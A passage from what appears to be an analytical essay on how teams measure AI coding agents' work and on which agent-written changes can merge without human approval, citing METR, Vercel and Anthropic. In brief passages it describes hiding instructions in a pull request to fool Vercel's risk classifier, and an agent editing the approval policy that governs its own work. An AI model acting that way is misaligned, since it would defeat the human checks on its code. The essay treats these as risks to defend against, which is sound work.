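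Such a list is a poor basis for a manager to choose an agent anyway. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 8.3% of the repositories received pull requests from more than one of the five agents. Comparing Codex with Copilot therefore largely means comparing different projects, with different maintainers and habits.

Copilot and Codex also open pull requests differently. A maintainer assigns Copilot an issue, and Copilot opens the pull request itself, so its failures are public. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it. That developer may have thrown away several bad attempts that never reached GitHub.

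### What a merge leaves out

Even if everyone counted merge rates the same way, they would be weak evidence of quality. A merge records one decision, which sometimes involves only one person. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 39.7% of the agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Someone may have read the others without commenting, but the data don't record that. A merge also doesn't prove that the agent's code was good when submitted, since a maintainer may have fixed it before merging.

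Rejections are just as ambiguous. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) follows the usual convention of counting every pull request closed without merging as rejected. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Of these reasons, only a failed build or test points to a fault in the code, since a duplicate may be a good fix submitted after another one.

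Another study in the same summary used a language model to classify rejected pull requests that had review comments, and found that most of the problems were functional, meaning the code didn't do its job. Both findings can be true. Reviewers probably comment more on changes they have examined than on ones they ignore, so a sample of commented rejections will contain more faults found in review.

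A company would learn more by tracking each change after it is merged and counting reverts and the faults the change caused. Some companies, including Vercel, count reverts. This measure also misses some failures. The faster export that lost its audit log would have counted as a success for months, because nobody had a reason to revert it before the auditor asked.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

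METR came closer to measuring the quality of the code itself by having maintainers review changes without knowing whether a person or an agent had written them. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, an agent writes a fix and a program tests it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests.

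The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. The artificial conditions may account for some of the refusals, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The maintainers also rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, on which competent reviewers can differ.

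METR treated the 68% as the standard an agent would have to match. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50% (34 divided by 68). On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

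Maintainers rejected some of the changes only because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem in the issue, although they had passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes did not solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many issues where earlier models had failed, but with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality.

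All this happened on small jobs. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, only a little more than the contractor's time-zone fix.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a person would normally revise a change after the first review. METR therefore cautions that the result doesn't show that agents can't satisfy a maintainer. Better instructions might have solved many of the problems with style. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

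The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so it isn't safe to assume that half of a current agent's passing changes would fail review. The study provides little basis for estimating the current share. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the difference is smaller and not statistically significant when METR includes only the models that were the best of their time. A team can get its own figure by having an engineer review a sample of passing changes without knowing which ones came from an agent.

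### Which task will fail?

Suppose the invoicing company does this and finds that its agent gets 80% of tickets right. A manager who assigns it ten tickets should expect two failures. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. She can't tell from the average which tickets will fail, so unless something else sets them apart, she has to have all ten checked.

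The length of a task is one clue to whether an agent can be relied on to complete it. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon were exactly 16 hours, the agent would fail at about half of the two-day jobs a manager gave it. METR's 80% horizons are more useful to a manager, since few employers would keep a contractor who failed at every second job. These horizons are shorter, and a model still fails at one in five tasks of that length.

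METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound with no useful upper bound. A company cannot use it to decide whether to leave an agent unsupervised for a week.

Task length is also a guide to difficulty only for some kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety checked whether longer tasks in the Remote Labor Index were harder for models, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. The models could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI. But engineers do more than code, and a ticket that includes checking how a screen looks or feels may be harder for an agent than its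 length suggests.

Ehsani and colleagues found that larger pull requests were merged less often. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* found high acceptance rates for documentation with all the agents, including 92% for Codex. A manager could therefore reasonably start an agent on documentation and small changes. But these too are averages, and even a one-line change to how the product rounds tax can make every invoice wrong.

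It also matters whether the same tasks fail each time. An agent with a 50% success rate might always complete half of its tickets and never the other half, or it might have an even chance on every ticket. A manager can find out which by running some old tickets several times. If the same tickets keep failing, the manager can learn what they have in common and give that kind of work to a person. If different tickets fail each time, running a ticket again may produce a good result, but someone has to be able to recognise it.

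## Can people still review what agents write?

Engineers need time to judge whether a result is good. Suppose the invoicing company has ten engineers who each spend five hours a week on reviews, the top of the range that OpenAI's guide gives for an average developer. At 30 minutes a change, their 50 hours let them review 100 changes a week. The team produces 80, so they have time to spare.

Then the engineers start giving tickets to agents, and output rises to 167 changes a week. If reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each change, 67 are waiting at the end of the first week and 268 at the end of the fourth. If they instead clear the queue every Friday, they have about 18 minutes for each.

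Hiring more engineers doesn't help if they use agents too, because each would produce 16.7 changes a week and have time to review only ten. Engineers could review for more than eight hours a week, and agents should free up some of the time for this, but engineers may prefer to use that time to run more agents.

### What happened at one company

The rise from 80 to 167 is based on the increase that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured at a mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI coding tools. In the researchers' records, which cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times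 as many.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they attributed about a 1.5-fold increase to the tools, and some stricter methods gave a smaller figure. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

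The changes also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. If reading time grew in proportion, the invoicing team would need 52 minutes per change instead of 30, and its 50 hours of review a week would cover 57 changes instead of 100.

The company coped mostly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review spread to most pull requests.

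Reviewers were doing much more than before, even though those percentages fell. Of every 100 pull requests before the increase, people reviewed 89 and commented on 39. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and people reviewed roughly 211 of them and commented on 65. The number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read these pull requests carefully before approving them, but the records don't show how often they did.

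Pull requests that received a commented human review also took longer to finish. Before the increase, nine in ten of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

He and colleagues used the company's own label for AI-written pull requests to compare them with others by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. So the decline in human review seems to have come from the volume of changes, and it affected code that people wrote too.

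### Did quality suffer?

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. They also checked whether AI-written changes needed repair soon after merging. Within a week of merging one, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general.

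These figures could mean that the missing reviews had never caught much, or that automated review caught the same faults. The study can't rule out either explanation and claims only that quality did not drop suddenly. Counts of reverts and quick fixes miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain, and the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. Reverts per developer did go up, but more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the growing total can hide the increase.

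The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, with generous budgets and many new repositories. The authors therefore regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound, and a company whose output rises less will put less strain on its reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that reviewers at many organisations were not yet under as much strain. It covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same rate as in early 2024.

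The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%. The people who submit the most code apparently get the least review, as one would expect if colleagues have limited time for each of them.

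### What reviewers leave on record

Human review of agents' work looks rare on GitHub as a whole. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by agents, and 16% had visible human participation in the review.

Duma and colleagues also compared reviews in repositories where the dataset had pull requests from both agents and people. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, but it suggests that the low overall figure has more to do with the repositories than with who wrote the code. The overall figure also understates how often people read the changes, because the study counts a silent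 approval as no review.

About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone who gives such an order may have looked only at a failed check. A manager who counts human comments to measure how closely people read agents' code will therefore overestimate it. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classify as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

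*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 pull requests by GitHub Copilot. Of those that developers then merged, 62% had no extra commits from the developer. Developers also assigned the same issue to Copilot several times and received a pull request for each attempt. This is sensible when the agent is cheap, but somebody has to compare the attempts. If the invoicing team ran every ticket twice and read both results, it would double its review work without merging anything more.

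*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a more worrying pattern in open-source pull requests that people produced with AI. Of the merged ones, 79% had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors who owned little of the codebase got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people worked without AI, contributors with no ownership waited longer. That caution makes sense, because a newcomer is least likely to know, for example, that changing a stored date will break the reminder emails. AI doesn't necessarily give the newcomer that knowledge, though it may make the code look as if its author had it. The newcomers' changes may also have been simpler, which would make the quick approvals less of a concern.

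When people do engage with AI-written code, it seems to take more of their time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that, across 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. He et al. found no increase in the number of rounds at their company, but the rounds were longer. Either way, a team that bases its review hours on its experience with human authors will probably set aside too few.

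### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter than these records suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, asking each matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

They also said they wanted different evidence for AI-written changes than for a colleague's. For a colleague's change, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For an AI-written change, 55% said they approved once they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves, and 24% relied mainly on the tests. If they ran out of time and were still unsure about part of a change, 19% would usually block a person's pull request, while 44% would usually block an AI's.

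These standards are hard to meet in 18 minutes per change. The same researchers' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which apparently uses the same respondents, reports that 78% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Many had begun to ration their attention. Two thirds wanted the tests to pass before they looked at an AI-written change, and 57% wanted a clear description. About half put off very large changes that the submitter hadn't broken up, and 13% left AI-written changes until last.

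Some respondents suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open. If the invoicing company similarly limited each engineer to ten changes a week, its reviewers could keep their half hour. The company would give up 67 changes a week, but it doesn't have time to review those properly.

The survey can't show whether reviewers follow the standards they report. People who answer a questionnaire about code review may be more careful than average, and anyone asked about human code and then about AI code can guess which answer sounds responsible. Silent approvals doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, which suggests that reviewers may not keep to their standards under pressure, although the survey covered different people.

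An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, tested behaviour more directly. It asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision and varied whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds in ordinary work, having agents submit smaller and simpler changes will help more than warning reviewers that an agent wrote them. At He's company, after the doubling goal, the median AI-written pull request had 66 lines, compared with 41 for the rest.

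### What review teaches

Even if the missing reviews would have caught no faults, the team may have lost a chance to share knowledge of the code. *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is the usual source for the finding that review spreads knowledge through a team as well as catching defects, and He and colleagues cite it for this. In the time-zone example, the reviewer learned that correcting the stored date would break the reminder emails. If she had already known that and the contractor hadn't, he would have learned it from her comment. Two people would then have known it, and either could have fixed the next problem with dates.

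When an agent writes a fix, the engineer who approves it can still learn from reading it, but there is no human author to learn from the engineer's comments. The team can add the lesson to the agent's instruction file, as Anthropic does, and a new engineer could read it there. However, a rule in a long list is easier to forget than a conversation about one's own mistake.

Often only one person works with the agent, so nobody else learns from the work. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* (2026) describes an analysis of 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular GitHub repositories. In 79% of them, the same developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which appears to be that analysis, found that only 11% involved two or more people. Even in large projects, developers most often worked alone with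 the agent.

That is hard to reconcile with the 16% in which Duma and colleagues saw any human part in the review. The analysis presumably counts some activity that leaves no comment as reviewing. It also describes an early period. The median project had only one or two agent pull requests in three months of 2025, and many small projects have a single maintainer whether people or agents write the code. The 79% is therefore weak evidence about a company with ten engineers where someone else must approve the code. It does show how easily it can become normal for one engineer to assign a task, correct the result and merge it. If that engineer leaves, the company may have nobody who has read the code.

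### Junior engineers

Junior engineers have the most to lose, because they learn from comments on their own code and from reading other people's. Reviewers seem less willing to write such comments when they think an AI produced the code. Rahman and colleagues asked people how their communication had changed, and 28% of the 195 who gave a substantive answer described becoming more direct or less inclined to teach. One wrote, "I stopped writing long educational comments for PRs that look like unmodified AI output." Respondents also ranked writing feedback lower among the activities that take up their review time.

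It is hard to blame the reviewers. A reviewer might spend 20 minutes explaining time zones to help a junior colleague learn, but that time is mostly wasted if the colleague only passes the explanation to an agent. The reviewer often can't tell whether the colleague is trying to learn, so a junior engineer who used an agent and wants to understand its code may get the same curt reply as one who doesn't care.

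Junior engineers may also ask colleagues fewer questions. Sarah Wells, a software engineering consultant, told LeadDev that developers now have conversations with agents that they might once have had with colleagues. She worries that juniors can't judge whether an agent's suggestion is sensible. This is one consultant's observation, but it fits research cited by He and colleagues, which found that mostly experienced developers could check and debug AI output. Those developers mostly learned to do this by writing code and having others criticise it. If fewer people learn that way now, companies will have fewer capable reviewers in a few years, and probably even more to review.

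Open-source projects face a version of the same problem, since many people get their first reviews there. Rahman and colleagues report a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 repositories under growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors had probably submitted poor AI-written code, and others may have run into projects' defences against it.

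Wells herself expects code review to stop being the main way engineers share knowledge, and thinks they will share it at a higher level than the code. She may be right. If agents write and repair most of the code, an engineer may need to know why the product stores dates as it does, but not which function converts them. There is also some evidence that people can take over AI-assisted code they haven't seen before. In *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers who extended code that others had written with AI help had no more trouble than those who extended code written without it. But a person had worked on that code with the AI. It would be harder to fix a fault at night in code that an agent wrote alone and can't repair.

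### Replacing the lessons

A team could restore the second person without reviewing everything twice. Once a week, an engineer could choose one change that an agent made for her and explain it to a colleague who hadn't seen it. He would ask questions like the reviewer's about the stored date. If she couldn't answer, they would have found a part of the product that nobody understands. More than half of the respondents to Rahman and colleagues would similarly ask a newcomer they suspected of submitting unexamined AI output to show that they understand the change before review begins.

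The team could set aside some tickets for junior engineers to code by hand and have a senior colleague review their work. It could also use the surplus of agents' changes as teaching material, with a junior engineer reviewing a change first and then comparing notes with a senior one. Changes that the team later reverted would be especially useful, because the team already knows what was wrong with them.

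Courtney Miller, a computer scientist at George Washington University, recommends question-and-answer channels, short conversations in daily meetings and demonstrations of how colleagues work with agents, according to LeadDev. These would mainly spread skill in using the tools, so an engineer could become very good at instructing agents and still know little about how the company's invoices work.

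All of this takes time from people who already have too little. If each of the ten engineers spent one hour of weekly review time on teaching, the team would lose ten of its 50 review hours, enough to review 20 changes. A manager who measures the team by merged pull requests will notice the loss immediately, but the benefit may not appear until someone leaves or an agent fails.

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these remedies works. LeadDev reports opinions, and the survey respondents were describing rules they would like to have. A company could test the weekly explanations on a small scale by introducing them in half of its teams. After six months, it could ask engineers in every team to find, without an agent's help, a fault planted in agent-written code that they had neither assigned nor approved. If the teams with the explanations were no faster or more accurate, the company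 could use the time for something else.

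## Which changes can go in without a person's approval?

A team that can't read every change properly can choose which ones to read. If a reviewer at the invoicing company spends 18 minutes on a corrected typo in the help pages, she has 18 minutes less for a change to how the product calculates tax. Amazon, Vercel and the team behind Anthropic's Claude Code have each adopted a rule about which changes need a person's approval. Amazon's rule depends on who wrote the change and how, while the other two rules depend mostly on what the change does.

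### Amazon's senior sign-off

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had told staff in an internal email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing linked a trend of incidents to changes made with generative AI. Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, in addition to its ordinary code review.

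Amazon disputes the cause. According to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, a spokesperson said that only one of the outages was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code and that Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, was not involved. An AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing any code, for example by giving an engineer bad advice. So if Amazon's account is right, requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted code would have prevented few of these outages, perhaps none. There seem to be no published figures on what happened after the rule came in.

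Spiros Xanthos, who runs the software company Resolve AI, told IT Brew that very experienced developers have an intuition for how a live system behaves, which models lack because their input is mostly code. But Amazon's rule applies this knowledge to the wrong changes. It requires a senior engineer's approval when a junior engineer corrects a typo with an agent's help, but only the usual review when a senior engineer has an agent rewrite the payment code. The rule also depends on people admitting that they used AI.

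It would take a lot of reviewing time at the invoicing company too. Suppose three of the ten engineers are senior. The other seven submit about 117 changes a week, and the three seniors have 15 hours a week between them for reviews, which is less than eight minutes a change. They would have to approve most changes at a glance.

### How Vercel sorts its changes

Vercel tried the opposite approach on one of its largest codebases, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the codebase gets more than 400 pull requests a week, and each one used to need a person's approval. Changes took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. More than half of the approvals had no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of the changes in under five minutes. Vercel concluded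 that most of these reviews gave it no protection.

It built a classifier by instructing a language model, Google's Gemini, to sort each change into one of two risk tiers. The model reads the changed lines, the title and the description. High-risk changes affect logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests and refactors (rearrangements of code meant to leave its behavior unchanged). New features also count as low-risk if they are behind a feature flag (a switch that controls whether users get the feature) that is turned off.

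The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that it bases the label on the code rather than on a reassuring title. Regardless of the model's label, Vercel treats any change to 100 or more files as high-risk and requires a person to review any change to files that have designated owners.

Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards the high-risk label, since a needless review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, and almost no styling or documentation changes. About one security change in 12 still gets the low-risk label, and an agent can then approve it unless a hard rule applies. The model also defaults to the low-risk label if it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. At the invoicing company, a tidier version of a shared date function could look like a harmless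 refactor, because nothing in those lines shows that the reminder emails depend on it.

An attacker could also hide instructions to the classifier in a pull request. To limit such attacks, Vercel gives the model no tools and only two possible answers, strips out invisible characters, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. But an attacker who got a dangerous change labelled low-risk could still have it merged without review, which is worse than the worst case Vercel describes, in which one low-risk change gets approved. The rule about owned files would still stop some of these changes, which is a good reason to have rules that no text in a pull request can influence.

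### Three phases and a way to stop

Vercel introduced the system in phases. In the first phase, the classifier labelled every change but had no effect on merging. The team compared its labels with their own judgement and spent about three weeks rewriting its instructions until it was accurate enough. In the second phase, an agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link to report a mistake. In the third phase, the agent started approving low-risk changes, and its approval satisfied branch protection without a human reviewer. Authors could still ask for a human review.

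The team had decided beforehand to stop the experiment if engineers turned against the system, if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), or if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week. A rollback returns the live site to an earlier version.

Choosing these limits in advance was sensible, because a team that has already saved a lot of time will be tempted to explain away bad results. But the limit on reverts was loose. At 400 changes a week, a revert rate of 1.7% is about seven reverts and 5.1% is about 20. If the agent merged 232 of the 400 and nothing else changed, the team would have had to revert about 6% of the agent's merges before reaching the limit, which is far too high for changes that are supposed to be safe.

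The actual result was far better, with the team reverting none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. None of the rollbacks during the experiment came from a change that the agent had approved. The average time to merge across the codebase fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

### Why zero out of 671 is not proof

Vercel's conclusion that skipping review "made no measurable difference" is true, but the experiment had only two reverts, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

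If review had no effect on whether low-risk changes needed reverting, each revert would have a 43% chance of falling in the reviewed group, which contains 513 of the 1,184 changes. The chance that both reverts would fall in that group is (513/1,184)², or about 19%. A result this likely to occur by chance doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were safer.

It doesn't show that the two groups were equally safe either. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%. The same method gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for reviewed changes. So unreviewed changes could go wrong several times as often as reviewed ones, or several times less often. Even a 0.6% rate may be acceptable for a marketing site, because with 232 changes it means between one and two reverts a week.

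A bigger problem is that Vercel didn't assign changes to the two groups at random. It reports that 43% of low-risk changes still received voluntary reviews, and 513 out of 1,184 is 43%, so the comparison group seems to consist of changes that somebody chose to have reviewed. Engineers probably ask for a review more often when a change worries them. If the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, a similar revert rate in both groups could mean that review prevented some faults.

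About 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments. The experiment therefore mostly compares changes that no colleague approved with changes that a colleague approved without comment, and it gives little evidence of what a careful reviewer would have found.

Reverts also miss silent faults, such as the deleted audit log, and small mistakes that an engineer fixes with another change.

Vercel could remove the selection problem by randomly choosing which low-risk changes need a review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, it would need nearly 6,000 changes in each group, reviewed and unreviewed. At 400 changes a week, that would take more than half a year even if every change were low-risk.

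### The change that a person approved

The experiment may have helped more with the changes that still needed a person's review. The wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to nine. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Some of that rise may have come from the label, since reviewers who are warned that a change is risky know what to look for.

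Even with more time, reviewers still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, compared with 12.4% before. The only rollback during the experiment that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it.

The case shows that a person's approval shouldn't be the last protection for a dangerous change. For a redirect, a team could also require a test on a copy of the live site, release the change to 1% of visitors first, or ask for a second approval. The case doesn't show that human approval is useless. A fault that a reviewer stops never becomes an incident, so nobody can say how many others the reviewers caught in the same weeks.

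### No approval, one or two

The Claude Code team asks for that second approval on its riskiest code. Anthropic published an account of the team's review process on 15 October 2026, and the Japanese technology site @IT summarised it in detail. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, which is itself a coding agent. Daily merges to Anthropic's shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

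A classifier puts each change into one of three tiers. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a feature flag, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews and security checks. Ordinary product changes need one approval, as do changes to sensitive areas such as the automatic updater. Changes to the riskiest code need two. A second classifier can still require human approval when the tier doesn't, and changes to some files always need it.

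The team had been moving toward this for a while. Simon Willison, a programmer who spoke with its members in July 2026, wrote that they still reviewed critical changes manually but increasingly used automated review for the product's "outer layers".

Human approval is one of many checks, and a smaller company may find the others hard to copy. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and an agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reviews the changes. After that, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. Anthropic's own staff then use new features before customers do, and engineers can turn off a faulty feature without releasing a new version. The invoicing company has ten engineers and no large staff who send invoices all day and could try new features first. If it copied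 the tier that needs no approval without the other checks, it would take on more risk than Anthropic does.

Anthropic reports that between June and September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the share fell from 2% of 1,000 changes to 1.2% of 2,000, the number of reverts would have risen from 20 to 24. The share would also fall if agents submitted more trivial changes. Turning off a feature with its flag may not count as a revert. The figures also combine all three tiers, so they don't show how the changes that nobody approved turned out.

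The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, which would automatically tighten the approval rules if reverts or incidents increased. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. Vercel, which had far fewer changes to manage, did have limits that would have ended its experiment if exceeded.

### What counts as one approval?

@IT reports that the team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. When an agent writes the code, the author is presumably the engineer who gave it the task. If she is the one who approves the change, nobody else has to read it.

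Anthropic's customers now face the same choice. In November 2026 the company released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve pull requests on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts. One reviews the code. Another fixes failed checks and responds to reviewers' comments, but cannot approve or merge anything. The third, Claude Approvals, approves pull requests under a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores alongside the code. According to Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, the policy can also set whether the author counts towards the required number of human approvals.

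The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), citing the documentation, reports that a pull request can be merged without any action by a person if the policy allows it and the team has turned on GitHub's automatic merging. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in a mode where it only observes, much like Vercel's silent phase. It also warns that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", a warning that ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* also reports.

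Storing a policy alongside the code lets engineers see every change to it, but also lets an agent propose edits to the rules that govern its own work. The invoicing company should assign the policy file a human owner who must approve every edit, even a spelling correction.

GitHub had taken a similar step two months earlier. In May 2026 it told reviewers in a guide to use automated review as a first filter, not as a replacement for human review, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). On 1 September it announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an approval from its Copilot agent could count towards the number of approvals a codebase requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can turn it on and limit it to certain files. If someone adds to the change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a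 person's would.

Many teams set their repositories to require one approval when only people could give one. If an administrator lets an AI agent's approval count, that rule no longer guarantees that a person has read the change. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* explains that a team can keep the guarantee by requiring approval from the files' owners, giving every file an owner, and making sure the owners are people whose credentials no agent can use.

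### The case for ending human review

Under all these rules, important changes should still have a person's approval. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, takes a more radical view in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that agents have become capable enough to make human review unnecessary for most changes.

He first claims that agents can do everything review is for, at lower cost. They can look for bugs and security holes, enforce a team's conventions and explain the code to anyone who asks. Next, he argues that having agents write code while people review it is unsustainable. Agents' code tends to look right, so human reviewers will miss subtle errors and start approving changes by habit. People also can't review faster just because agents write faster. Finally, he argues that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time. It takes as long as ever,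 while each improvement in reviewing agents leaves fewer faults for a person to find.

Monperrus would still require a person's approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. Vercel does much the same. The disagreement is over how much work counts as routine. Monperrus includes bug fixes and small features, but the Claude Code team usually still wants one person to approve those.

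The second step of the argument is the most convincing. He and colleagues saw silent approvals double at a company whose output had grown to more than its reviewers could handle, and Vercel's reviewers approved a change that carried a warning. Asking the same people to approve even more changes won't make them read more carefully.

The first step is much weaker. Monperrus supports it partly with agents' scores on SWE-bench, but those measure whether an agent can write a fix that passes the tests. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of such fixes, though the models it studied are now old. An agent that writes good code may also be good at finding faults in other code, but that needs its own evidence. Monperrus says research still needs to compare how well agents and people find defects, and accepts that claims on either side rest on indirect evidence until it does. Until then,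 nobody can say how many faults a person would still catch after the agents have finished, and the third step depends on that number.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping people at the main decision points and having agents prepare the material for them. It cites a study in which reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. The study looked at people using AI, so it doesn't directly test agents that work alone, but it suggests that a reviewing agent shouldn't be judged by how many comments it leaves.

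Monperrus also responds to the worry that nobody is accountable when an agent approves a change. He points out that automated tests already block releases, and no company names a person responsible for each test result. The comparison is imperfect because a required test can only stop a change, and someone still has to approve the change when the tests pass. An approving agent can mistakenly let faulty code into the product, whereas a mistaken test failure takes an hour of an engineer's time.

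### Do agents miss the same faults?

Monperrus's proposal depends heavily on reviewing agents catching writing agents' mistakes. If both tend to miss the same mistakes, a second agent adds little. He accepts this risk and suggests requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a change goes in.

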